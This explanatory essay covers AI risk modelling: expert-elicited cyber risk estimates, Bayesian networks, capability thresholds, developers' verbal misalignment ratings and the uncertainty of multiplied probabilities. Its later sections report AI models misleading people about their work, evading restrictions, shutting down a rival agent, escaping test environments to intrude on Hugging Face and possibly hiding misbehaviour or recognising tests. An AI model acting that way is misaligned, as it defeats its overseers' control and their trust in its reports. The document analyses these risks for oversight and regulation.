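In two scenarios, espionage by the most capable states and ransomware at large companies, the estimated risk fell when attackers used the AI of 2025. This was partly because the simulated experts expected unreliable tools to hinder skilled attackers. It was also partly an artefact of the method, because the simulated experts often gave narrower and more symmetric ranges than those in the baseline. For example, if the range for criminal groups changes from 50–450 to 80–140 and the best guess remains 100, the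 mean drops from 150 to 103, which lowers the estimated risk by almost a third.

Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions, but think that comparisons between scenarios and factors could help people set priorities. The comparisons also need caution. For example, the team found that the number of attempts was never the main cause of a change in risk. But the simulated experts gave much lower answers than people when estimating quantities such as this, so human experts might have reached a different conclusion.

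The human estimates had problems too. An expert who disagrees with everyone else has some reason to give a wider range, but the correlation between an expert's distance from the group and the width of their ranges averaged only 0.38, and was as low as 0.08 for one expert. Another expert's estimate with AI was a third of the baseline, apparently without the expert noticing. The simulation gave all nine experts equal weight, whereas Cooke's classical model would have weighted them by their performance on questions with known answers.

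Murray and colleagues expect their method to underestimate the risk when very rare, very damaging attacks account for much of the harm, and they recommend modelling such attacks separately. The method uses experts' ranges for average damage, and people find it hard to allow for these attacks when they estimate an average.

### Two other designs

Anna Katariina Wisakanto and colleagues (2025) adapted probabilistic risk assessment to AI without starting from a few familiar kinds of attack. According to Jackson and colleagues, assessors work through a list of an AI system's capabilities, knowledge and access, and the areas of life it could affect. They trace paths from the system to possible harms and from harms back to the system, recording their assumptions and uncertainty. This makes unprecedented hazards easier to find, though Murray and colleagues warn that the number of scenarios could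 be overwhelming.

Assessors using Wisakanto's framework estimate the probability of a scenario from three parts:

P(scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, if it exists) × P(harm, if misused)

Risk models that use broad probability bands instead of exact values protect against spurious precision, but the resulting range can be very wide. For example, multiplying three probabilities with bands of 10–100%, 1–10% and 0.1–1% gives a range from one in a million to one in a thousand. A regulator could use that range to rule out a risk of 1 in 100, but not to tell whether the risk is below 1 in 10,000.

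*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes using a Bayesian network to help decide whether an AI system has crossed a risk threshold. A Bayesian network is a diagram of uncertain facts in which arrows show which facts affect the probability of others. When someone learns one of the facts, they can use Bayes' theorem to update the probabilities of the rest. Murray's team also uses a Bayesian network, but to calculate annual damage.

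Their case study is phishing, for which a simplified network might work as follows. Suppose a regulator considers the risk intolerable if AI more than doubles the success rate of phishing, and initially sees a 20% chance that it has. In a trial, AI-written emails fool as many people as emails by experts. That result has an 80% chance of occurring if the threshold has been crossed and a 30% chance if it hasn't. The regulator's probability rises to:

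0.2 × 0.8 / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.3) = 40%

Companies then report more successful phishing, which is three times as likely if the threshold has been crossed as if it has not. If this evidence is independent of the trial, the probability that the threshold has been crossed rises to 67%. The regulator still has to decide what probability justifies each action. It might require an audit at 50% and stop a release at 90%.

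The network can include defences, such as email filters, which the cyber study leaves out. But it can't easily represent a cycle in which attackers adapt to the filters and the makers respond. It also needs many probabilities. If a fact depends on three others that can each be true or false, someone has to estimate its probability in eight cases, and with ten others the number rises to 1,024.

### When the incident data run out

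The cyber models have a baseline, but it is poor. Attackers don't publish their failures and many victims stay silent, so modellers rarely know how often each step of an attack succeeds. The baseline will also become harder to update because, as Jackson and colleagues point out, AI is becoming part of ordinary attacks in ways that are hard to see, so there will be fewer attacks without AI to compare with.

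For biological and loss-of-control hazards, more of the result depends on judgement:

| What modellers must estimate | Cyber attack | Biological misuse | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often it is attempted | Incomplete incident reports | At most an upper bound from the lack of attacks | Judgement |
| Whether each step succeeds | Some reports, mostly judgement | Some studies of what people can do with AI, mostly judgement | Tests of AI systems, mostly judgement |
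| What AI adds | Judgement based on benchmarks | Judgement based on benchmarks and studies | No comparison without AI |

Murray and colleagues note that the lack of biological attacks in recent years puts an upper bound on the risk. The bound is loose, though. By the rule of three, 30 years without a given kind of attack gives an upper bound of about 10% a year. If experts think AI doubles the risk, the bound becomes 20%, but the true risk might have risen from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 5,000. The doubling is also a judgement, because attackers did not have today's AI during those 30 years.

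Some researchers instead start with a hypothetical test result. For example, Murray's team cites work by Luca Righetti and John Halstead that assumes AI adds ten percentage points to the share of science and engineering undergraduates who could make a virus as complex as influenza. Righetti and Halstead then estimate how much this would raise the probability of an epidemic started by a lone attacker. Their estimate depends just as much on how many of the newly capable people would want to start an epidemic, which a study with volunteers could not show, although it could test the assumption about capability.

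Loss of control has no baseline because the risk does not exist without AI. Attacks that nobody has yet attempted pose a similar problem, because the baseline number of attackers is zero and multiplying zero by any increase still gives zero. Experts therefore have to estimate an absolute number without past catastrophes to compare it with. Near misses could provide rates for some of the steps, as precursors do for reactors, but Jackson and colleagues consider these near misses poorly documented.

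Neither kind of hazard has an equivalent of MITRE ATT&CK, so modellers also have to decide what the steps are. Murray's team believes its method can extend to both, since each involves an actor, a series of steps and a measurable harm, but has so far tested it in depth only on cyber attacks.

Touzet and colleagues suggest requiring guarantees against events that nobody is prepared to accept and using probabilities for the remaining risks. This resembles the aviation rule that no single failure may cause a catastrophe. For AI, the difficulty is finding a guarantee that engineers can verify.

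### Problems raised at an expert workshop

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson et al., 2026) reports on a workshop where 22 specialists discussed the obstacles to reliable AI risk models.

Most current models treat their factors as independent, which can make their ranges too narrow. An AI system that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at hiding it, so an expert who underestimates one ability is likely to underestimate the other. In the ransomware example, the combined range for the three steps was about 7% to 55% if the errors were unrelated, but it would be 4% to 77% if they always went in the same direction. Drawing all the values in each simulation from one expert captures some of this correlation, because a pessimistic expert tends to be pessimistic throughout, but it misses errors that all the experts share.

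Modelling every connection is rarely practical. Five factors form 10 pairs that could be related, and ten form 45. Modellers would have to estimate the strength of each connection, usually without data, and this could add more uncertainty than it removes.

If testers fail to bring out an AI system's full abilities, or the system deliberately performs badly, its benchmark scores will be too low, and so will the risk estimates for every scenario. Murray and colleagues expect that adding this possibility to their models would matter more than any other factor.

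The workshop participants also noted that modellers can study only a fraction of the possible scenarios, so their totals may be lower bounds. A lower bound can show that a risk is too high, but not that it is acceptable. Suppose a regulator's limit is $5 billion a year. If nine scenarios add up to $8 billion, the total exceeds the limit, and adding more scenarios can only raise it. If they add up to $1 billion, the scenarios left out could still account for more than $4 billion.

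Even this works only if the estimates for the nine scenarios aren't too high and don't overlap. In the cyber study, the scenario about criminals who steal and sell passwords includes the damage from ransomware attacks that use those passwords, so adding the ransomware scenarios could count some of that damage twice.

The most basic difficulty is that AI risk modellers have no past catastrophes to compare their estimates with, whereas insurers can compare a flood model with records of floods. The modellers also hope to help prevent the events that would make such a comparison possible.

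Finally, the participants were concerned about using language models as experts on the dangers of language models. A gap in a system's training data could make it misjudge attacks on unfamiliar targets, and a more capable system might recognise the purpose of the questions and bias its answers. The tests so far mainly measure consistency. In one, Murray and colleagues asked simulated experts for the same estimates using Cybench scores and then BountyBench scores, and the answers differed by no more than 3.6 percentage points, but an expert who is always wrong in the same way would also pass that test. In the cyber study, simulated experts sometimes gave a lower risk estimate for an AI system that could solve harder tasks, which should not happen if that system can also solve all the easier ones.

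The practical case for simulated experts is that few people understand both AI and biology, or have a month to spare, and a language model would only have to be as good as a human expert to be useful. The human answers haven't been proven accurate either, so when human and simulated experts differ by a factor of ten, no one yet knows which group is closer to the truth.

### Partial checks

Modellers can test parts of their work even without catastrophes to compare it with. Jackson and colleagues describe three ways to do this.

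In a sensitivity analysis, the modeller varies one input within its plausible range to see how much the result changes. The more it changes, the more an error in that input matters, and the more valuable better evidence about it would be. The analysis can't show that the inputs are right or reveal a missing step. When Murray and colleagues ran this analysis on their cyber models, all four factors contributed about equally to the uncertainty, so no single study would make the totals much more certain.

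Modellers can build several models of the same risk with different structures and compare the results. If the results differ, modellers can look for the assumption responsible. Similar results are more reassuring, particularly if the models rank possible safeguards in the same order, because a company choosing between two safeguards may not need to know the total damage. But the models could share a mistake, especially if they rely on the same experts and benchmarks. When weather forecasters combine models, they give more weight to those that have predicted well. AI risk modellers can't yet do this for catastrophes, because none of their models has a record of predicting them.

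The third check is to test a component in an experiment. Researchers can give a hacking task to two groups of novices, only one of which has AI, and compare the difference in their success with the modellers' estimate. If the modellers publish their prediction first, they can't adjust it to fit the result. The experiment can show that an estimate for one step is badly wrong, but not how many criminals will make the attempt or how much damage they will do. The result also may not apply to the next AI system.

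Cyber risk models can also be checked against observed attacks, because ransomware attacks are frequent enough to count. Murray and colleagues use one of their models to predict that, once AI systems can solve every BountyBench task, criminal groups will on average carry out substantially more attacks in which they both steal and lock files. They expect the increase to be large enough for security companies to notice. If no increase appears, the model probably needs revising. The cause of an increase would be harder to establish, because criminals' methods and companies' defences will have changed at the same time as the AI.

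## How AI developers and regulators rate hazards without a probability

AI developers release new systems every few months, and nobody can yet check a risk model's predictions of catastrophe against events. Developers and regulators have therefore adopted methods for rating a hazard without a reliable probability. Some methods use capability thresholds, levels of AI ability at which a developer has said it needs stronger safeguards. Others describe the risk in words such as "low".

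### What the rules ask for

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a voluntary framework for managing AI risk. The framework's chapter *Framing Risk* (2023) defines risk much as engineers do, and adds that being unable to measure an AI risk does not imply that the risk is high or low. The Cartagena Protocol takes a similar position on genetically modified organisms.

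NIST leaves each organisation to decide how much risk is acceptable, but it advises developers to stop work safely where "catastrophic risks are present" until they can manage those risks. This is hard to apply to an event with no known probability. If "present" means that a catastrophe is possible, following the advice would halt a great deal of work. If it means that a catastrophe is fairly likely, a developer who can't measure the risk can't tell whether the advice applies.

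In July 2025, the White House asked NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023). That request does not affect the framework's statement about measurement, but NIST has not finished the revised version.

Developers of the most capable general-purpose AI models can follow the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code's safety chapter requires them to estimate the probability and severity of every "systemic" risk, meaning large-scale harm from such models. The estimate can be a probability distribution, a score or a pair of words, such as "unlikely" for probability and "high" for impact. A developer without a usable number can therefore still comply with the code, as a medical device manufacturer can with ISO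 14971.

The developer also has to add a safety margin for what its assessment may have missed. The size of the margin depends partly on how accurate similar assessments have been. This resembles NASA's allowance for unknown and underappreciated risks, though AI developers have few assessments old enough to check. The developer may proceed only if it judges the risks acceptable. It must explain this judgement to the EU's AI Office and list the foreseeable conditions under which the judgement would no longer hold.

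California's SB 53, a 2025 law, sets numerical thresholds for the severity of a catastrophic risk but describes its likelihood only in words, without requiring a probability estimate. In the text from AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk" that an advanced model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, certain crimes committed by a model without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades control.

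The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* contrasts this wording with that of New York's RAISE Act as proposed, which covered only harm that was a "probable consequence" of a developer's activities. It would be much easier for a developer to deny that an unprecedented catastrophe was probable than to deny that anyone had foreseen it.

| Rule | How to state likelihood | How to state severity | Who decides whether to release a model |
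|---|---|---|---|
| NIST framework (voluntary) | No set form | No set form | The organisation |
| EU Code | Numbers or words | Numbers or words | The developer, which must justify its decision to the AI Office |
| SB 53 | "Foreseeable and material" | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage | The developer, under a framework it has written and published |

### Capability thresholds

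Both SB 53 and the EU Code rely on capability thresholds. Developers can test a model's capabilities even when there are no past catastrophes to count. A capability threshold addresses only the probability that a dangerous capability exists, the first of three probabilities in Wisakanto's framework. Once a model crosses the threshold, the developer adds safeguards without estimating the probability of misuse or of harm. Unlike the medical rule for unknown probabilities, this approach gives no upper bound on the risk.

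The EU Code requires developers to set at least one measurable threshold that the model has not yet reached, and to estimate when their models will reach it. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution. Unlike a forecast of catastrophe, this estimate could be graded with a scoring rule within a few years.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets High and Critical thresholds for biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement capabilities. In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how its practices fit SB 53 and the EU Code, but kept the *Preparedness Framework* as the foundation.

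According to The Decoder, OpenAI tracks an ability only if the danger is plausible, measurable, severe, new and irreversible. It puts less well understood dangers in a separate research category. The "measurable" condition means that a danger has no threshold until OpenAI has worked out how to test for it. This fits poorly with the safety standards, which require controls even for a hazard that nobody can measure.

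### OpenAI's "High" and "Critical"

A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal.

In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model that it treated as High in cybersecurity. It chose this rating as a precaution, without definite evidence that the model had reached the threshold.

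The same happened at the next level in August, when OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it "cannot rule out" Critical abilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. It had reached this conclusion the night before, after a few days of tests and expert assessments. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls and began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including in training.

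*Path to Astra* (2026) describes the positive evidence OpenAI had by 1 September. Astra had a perfect score on a public test of exploiting known flaws. Because the model might have seen the answers in training, OpenAI built another test from 20 recently disclosed flaws, and Astra found two previously unknown flaws while taking it. In expert-led trials, Astra also broke into a well-protected browser and operating system. OpenAI concluded that Astra was Critical. If OpenAI had waited for this evidence before acting, Astra would have spent more than three weeks under weaker controls.

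The decision to release Astra depended on its safeguards, for which the burden of proof was less clear. OpenAI believed that they would "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. *Path to Astra* reports that the model refused 91.5% of requests in tests designed to get around its restrictions, compared with 59% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

This is a large improvement, but 91.5% is hard to translate into a level of risk. An attacker who made ten independent attempts, each with an 8.5% chance of success, would succeed at least once 59% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI has other safeguards that can catch a request the model fails to refuse. The critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues that the framework is not much of a commitment because its sections on safeguards generally do not specify a level of assurance.

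OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and in *Safety overview* (2026) called it the most capable model it had ever broadly deployed. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* (2026) reports that in November OpenAI also rated GPT-6 Cyber as Critical, but released it only to a small group of vetted customers. The two models have the same rating, although far fewer people can use GPT-6 Cyber.

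Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that OpenAI was revising its Preparedness Framework. In November, OpenAI described its newer procedures, which include safety cases, in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence for each claim, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Engineers have long written them for nuclear plants and railways.

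According to the Chinese news site IT Home (2026), OpenAI requires stronger evidence throughout training that a model behaves as intended, and accepts that this will slow releases. A reviewer can reject a release because its safety case has a gap in the argument, even if no test has found a danger. How much protection this gives depends on whether the reviewer is free to reject the release.

### Anthropic's "very low" and "low"

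Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, rates the risk of misalignment in words. A misaligned model pursues aims or takes actions that its developers did not intend. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) judged that there was a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that such actions by models in use in summer 2025 would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe.

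Anthropic's risk rating was still "very low" in February 2026 but rose to "low" in August, according to the Japanese trade publication ITmedia (2026). The August assessment, *Risk Report* (Anthropic, 2026), covers Claude Mythos 5 and a slightly more capable unreleased model. In tests, Mythos 5 had misled people about the quality of its work, tried to get around restrictions and shut down a competing AI agent. Anthropic thought the evidence could still plausibly support "very low".

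In September, the *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic, 2026) gave the model the same "low" rating and referred readers to the August report for the reasons. That report covered models up to 15 July, more than two months before Opus 5.5 came out. Its argument applies to Opus 5.5 only if the new model is no more dangerous in the relevant ways than the models it covered, and Anthropic has to support that with new tests.

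The "low" rating for Opus 5.5 covers only catastrophic harm from misalignment. Anthropic assesses the risks from chemical and biological weapons and from automated AI research separately.

The August report resembles a safety case, with eight main claims and evidence under each. The claims about misalignment that arises by accident are also in words:

| Kind of misalignment | Anthropic's rating | Would Anthropic prevent a catastrophe? |
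|---|---|---|
| Already known | Expected harm is low | Likely |
| Unknown, severe and present in most situations | Very unlikely to exist | Somewhat likely |
| Unknown, severe and present only in some situations | Expected harm is low | Likely |

A modeller can't multiply "very unlikely" by "somewhat likely" the way they can multiply 20% by 50%. Anthropic gives its overall conclusions without percentages, so a reader can't tell whether the change from "very low" to "low" means the risk doubled or rose a hundredfold.

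Anthropic uses four lines of evidence to argue that severe, widespread misalignment is very unlikely: experience with earlier models, experiments in which researchers deliberately trained models to misbehave, the way it trained the current models, and tests of their behaviour. Based on any one line alone, it rates such misalignment as only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". The stronger conclusion is reasonable if the four lines are largely independent.

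However, *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, points out that much of the argument depends on another claim, that the models are unlikely to be good at hiding misbehaviour from Anthropic's checks. A lack of observed misbehaviour is good evidence that there is none only if that claim is true.

If each of four lines of evidence has a 25% chance of missing a severe problem, and the misses are independent, the chance that all four miss it is 1 in 256. If there is also a 10% chance that the model can hide the problem from all four, that chance rises to about 1 in 10. Assuming independence in this case is the same mistake as treating two pumps as independent when they share a power supply.

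Anthropic lists this weakness among the report's limitations. *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* (Kumari, 2026) reports the company's concern that models may recognise tests more often than researchers think and behave differently in them. In a November post on safety testing, Anthropic wrote that "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it" (Ryan, *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, 2026).

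### What outside reviewers found

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, has reviewed Anthropic's sabotage risk reports since the first one. It examined both the redacted and unredacted versions of that report for its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6 (March 2026) found that Anthropic had generally presented its evidence clearly but could have added more analysis in places.

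Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), three METR researchers, assessed the August rating for misalignment in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They describe the review as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. A review of this kind can find gaps in the company's argument but not evidence the company missed. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but made no redactions. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that METR questioned the method but affirmed that the risk was low.

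METR had much more access for its November assessment, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed with Anthropic's verbal rating that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought those models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated AI research.

The threshold is crossed when AI causes a sustained doubling of the pace of AI development. Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2, which it was then releasing, had not crossed it. Mowshowitz objects to that decision in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026). He cites METR's estimate that AI had sped up research at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. The estimate was for a different internal model, but he considers its abilities reasonably close to those of Mythos 5.2.

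This evidence isn't good enough for a developer who has to show that the factor is below 2, or for a critic who has to show that it is above 2. Under OpenAI's "cannot rule out" rule for Astra, that uncertainty would have been enough to decide against the model.

Mowshowitz tentatively agreed that the risk of misalignment was still "low", but called such ratings "a function of vibes". He also agreed that Mythos 5.2 had not reached Anthropic's higher threshold for biological weapons, and asked what test result would have changed that decision. If a developer doesn't settle this in advance, it can explain away each small increase.

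### The 2026 intrusions as possible precursors

AI agents gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computer systems several times in 2026. In July, OpenAI's agents left an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Brazilian magazine Exame (2026) reported that METR found about 1,200 agents had communicated through an unauthorised channel and about 700 had joined the intrusion. Claude models caused four other incidents, which Anthropic examined in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

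These incidents may be precursors of a catastrophe in which developers lose control of an AI system. They involved some of the same steps. The agents broke in and took unauthorised actions, and the barriers around them failed. Risk modellers now know that this combination can happen.

The Claude incidents are stronger evidence of poor containment than of a model's willingness to attack real targets. The models were told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had given them access. All four incidents also occurred in tests built by the same outside partner so, like the three damaged reactors at Fukushima, they should not be counted as independent failures.

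The incidents also don't provide a meaningful rate, because the rate depends on what counts as a trial. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet, and found three incidents, a rate of 1 in 47,000. After finding a fourth in a set of transcripts it had missed, it searched about 481 million transcripts from many kinds of work. That search found the same four incidents and no others as serious, a rate of 1 in 120 million. The second rate is about 2,600 times lower, mostly because the wider search included so many tasks that gave Claude no similar opportunity.

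The wider search could also have missed some incidents. It found all four known ones, but even if those four were typical, this gives 95% confidence only that the search catches at least 47% of such incidents, because 0.47⁴ is about 0.05.

To get a rate of catastrophes from a rate of intrusions, AI risk modellers would need the probabilities of the steps in between, and they have nothing like a reactor's fault and event trees to take them from. The chance that an intrusion becomes a catastrophe might be 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10 million. The record of intrusions can't be used to tell which, and the models and their safeguards keep changing.

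Developers can use the incidents to design better tests and controls without knowing the rate. OpenAI based a test on the Hugging Face intrusion to see whether a model would attack the surrounding systems instead of doing its task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack them in 56% of tests and Astra in none. By the rule of three, even if Astra made no attempts in 100 such tests, its true rate could still be as high as 3%. The result would also be less reassuring if Astra detected that it was being tested.

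The EU Code and California's SB 53 treat near misses differently. Under the EU Code, a near miss can require a developer to reassess its whole safety framework. SB 53 requires developers to report "critical safety incidents", but three of the four kinds involve actual harm. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to escape controls, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. An intrusion that hurts nobody may fit none of these, so California's records could omit many of the most useful precursors.

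### Who bears the cost of missing evidence

Under both the American military standard and the medical rule, missing evidence counts against the company, which must pay for more evidence or better safeguards.

OpenAI accepted similar drawbacks when it could not rule out Critical abilities in Astra. Its stricter controls delayed parts of the model's development and release, and Constantin reports that the new monitoring adds a computing overhead of about 20%. In September, after another model in training got around network restrictions, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT Home.

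Anthropic's "low" rating leaves the public with more of the risk from missing evidence. The rating depends partly on the company not having found signs of hidden misalignment. If a model can hide those signs, the public faces a larger risk but the rating stays the same. Anthropic raised the rating in August, so doubt had some effect, but it released Opus 5.5 with the higher rating a month later. The military matrix does not allow a "Low" rating for a catastrophe.

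Safety standards also differ from AI practice in who accepts the remaining risk. In a military programme, an authorised government official must accept it before anyone is exposed to it. Under SB 53, developers write their own thresholds, apply them and decide whether to release the model, while the state receives summaries. The EU Code gives the AI Office much more information, but the developer is still the first to judge what is acceptable.

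This arrangement depends heavily on a company's willingness to act on bad news. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned in autumn 2026. He argued that AI companies are not nearly careful enough and that new rules will not help unless the culture changes (Mowshowitz, *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, 2026).

In November, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that AI developers agree on a level of capability that none of them will exceed until they can monitor their models better, Exame reports. They would also agree on what a company must demonstrate before going further, and no developer would go further without that evidence. He suggests measuring capability partly by how well a model predicts the next piece of text. But companies test this on different data, and they can make a model more capable after its initial training without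 changing the score, so Pachocki recommends combining several measures.

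## Where figures and labels claim more than the evidence supports

An AI developer that rates a risk as "low" leaves readers to guess how low. A modeller who puts the same risk at 1 in 370,000 a year seems to know much more, but may have no better evidence. The study that prompted the 2012 changes to the American military standard warned that requiring figures could create a "false sense of certainty", but verbal ratings can also create one.

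### Multiplying five guesses

Suppose a government wants to know how likely it is that attackers will use AI to black out an entire country for months. Nobody has ever done this, so an analyst estimates five factors and gives a range for each that she is 90% sure contains the true value:

| Factor | Best guess | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Serious attempts per year | 3 | 0.3–30 |
| Attackers get into the grid's control network | 3% | 0.3–30% |
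| They gain control of the equipment | 2% | 0.2–20% |
| They destroy enough of it to black out the country | 5% | 0.5–50% |
| Engineers take months to restore power | 3% | 0.3–30% |

The best guesses multiply to a probability of 2.7 in a million a year. Each guess could realistically be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, because nobody has studied these steps.

To find the uncertainty of the product, assume that the errors are independent and follow the log-normal curve that the Reactor Safety Study used. On a logarithmic scale, each range extends one power of ten either way. When independent errors combine, the squares of their widths add up:

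√(1² + 1² + 1² + 1² + 1²) = √5 ≈ 2.24

The product is therefore uncertain by a factor of about 170 (10^2.24) in either direction, with a 90% range from about 1 in 60 million to 1 in 2,000.

The average of this distribution is far above its middle value. On a normal curve, 90% of values lie within 1.645 standard deviations of the middle, so the natural logarithm of each factor has a standard deviation of ln(10)/1.645 = 1.40. Its variance is 1.40², or 1.96, and the five variances add up to 9.8. For a log-normal curve:

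mean / median = e^(variance/2) = e^4.9 ≈ 130

That puts the average at about 1 in 2,800 a year. This is slightly too high, because the curve allows some probabilities above 100%. Capping them at 100% lowers the average to about 1 in 3,600, which is still 100 times the analyst's original answer.

The average is the figure to use for the chance of a blackout next year. If the true rate is equally likely to be 1 in 1,000 or 1 in a million, that chance is about 1 in 2,000, and the lower rate hardly affects it. But the average depends mostly on the top few per cent of a curve that the analyst chose for convenience, so a different curve could change it substantially.

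If the five errors always went the same way, the product could be too high or too low by a factor of 100,000.

A more detailed model can make this worse. If a model multiplies ten quantities, each uncertain by a factor of ten, the product is uncertain by a factor of about 1,500 even if the errors are independent. Splitting an event into steps helps only if people know more about the steps than about the event itself.

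### The chance that the argument is wrong

The range of 1 in 60 million to 1 in 2,000 assumes that the five factors are the right ones. The analyst might have missed an easier way to cause the blackout, or made a mistake in her spreadsheet. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) point out in *Probing the Improbable* that a report can give the probability of a catastrophe only by assuming that its own argument is sound.

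Write X for the catastrophe and A for "the argument is sound". The probability a reader wants is:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

A report usually supplies only P(X | A). Suppose it is 1 in a billion, the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong, and the catastrophe has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening if it is. Then:

P(X) = 0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000001

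The probability is about 1 in a million, a thousand times the figure in the report, and nearly all of it comes from the chance that the report's argument is wrong. Making the calculation more precise would not help, because the probability would still be about 1 in a million even if the report had said 1 in a trillion.

Argument error matters much less for ordinary risks. Adding one in a million to a 10% risk makes no practical difference.

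Ord and colleagues accept that a mistake could just as easily make a moderate probability too high as too low, but almost any alternative to the report's figure of 1 in a billion is higher. They also apply their argument to their own paper. Even if there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and readers should trust the report, the probability is still about 1 in 10 million, a hundred times the report's figure.

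### How often do arguments fail?

Ord and colleagues looked at error rates in scientific publishing and hospitals. Journals had retracted about 6 in 100,000 of the papers in a large medical database. According to a statistical model, the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Studies suggested that hospital staff got doses wrong 1–2% of the time, even though a wrong dose can kill. Ord and colleagues expected risk analysts to do better, though not by many orders of magnitude, and considered 1 in 1,000 a reasonable estimate of the chance of a mistake in a simple calculation.

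They also distinguished three places where an argument can fail:

- The theory can be wrong. Lord Kelvin calculated from the Earth's heat that it was 20 to 40 million years old, because nobody yet knew about radioactive heating.
- The theory can be right but the model too narrow. The designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954 expected at most 8 megatons and got 15, because they had overlooked a reaction involving one form of lithium.
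- The calculation can be wrong. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

This evidence shows that serious errors are common enough to matter, but it does not measure how often a safety argument in physics is wrong. Many errors are harmless. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of statistical results contained mistakes, mostly in rounding or copying. Counting all such mistakes as flaws would raise P(not A) but lower P(X | not A), because a rounding error rarely causes an argument to miss a catastrophe. The answer depends only on the product of the two, and there is hardly any evidence about P(X | not A).

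### The collider case

Ord and colleagues tested their idea on particle colliders, which some people feared could destroy the Earth. One concern was that the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) in New York State could create a "strangelet", a hypothetical clump of matter that would convert everything it touched into more of itself.

The main reassurance about the collider was that cosmic rays cause similar collisions all the time, and the Moon and the stars are still there. Physicists used this fact to calculate that the probability of disaster was less than 2 in a billion per year of operation. Their argument had about 30 steps, so if each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, there was a 0.3% chance of an error somewhere. The published figure would then account for most of the risk only if the chance of disaster, given a flawed argument, were below about 1 in 1.5 million.

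In 2005, after the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that the safety case did not account for the survival bias behind the anthropic shadow. They corrected for this and put the risk at less than 1 in a trillion a year, so the flaw had not concealed a large risk.

The main worry about the more powerful Large Hadron Collider (LHC) near Geneva was black holes. The physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano answered it with three arguments. Tiny black holes should evaporate immediately. If they don't, they would have to lose their electric charge quickly to be dangerous at the collider yet harmless in nature, and current physics makes that loss unlikely. If they do lose it, the fast-growing ones would also have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

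A mistake in one of these arguments would not invalidate the other two. Ord and colleagues praised this approach but thought the report should not settle the matter. Suppose society would accept 1,000 expected deaths from the collider, with 6.5 billion lives at stake. If there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that the whole argument fails, the probability of disaster in that case must be below 0.15% to stay within that limit. Ord and colleagues saw no justification for assuming such a low probability without further argument.

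A physicist could argue that 0.15% is far too high because this type of collision happens constantly in nature. That may well be right, but someone would have to write down the argument and others would have to check it. The collider's safe operation since then adds little evidence. By the rule of three, 15 years without a disaster puts an upper bound of 20% on the annual probability of one, which is far too weak to support the 0.15% figure.

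Giddings and Mangano did not give a probability in their paper, but *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano spoke at a conference of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. Even if their argument had only a 1 in a billion chance of being wrong, and a disaster then had only a 1 in a billion chance of happening, the risk would be 10⁻¹⁸. That is 10²² times higher than 10⁻⁴⁰, so we can infer almost nothing about the actual risk from Mangano's figure.

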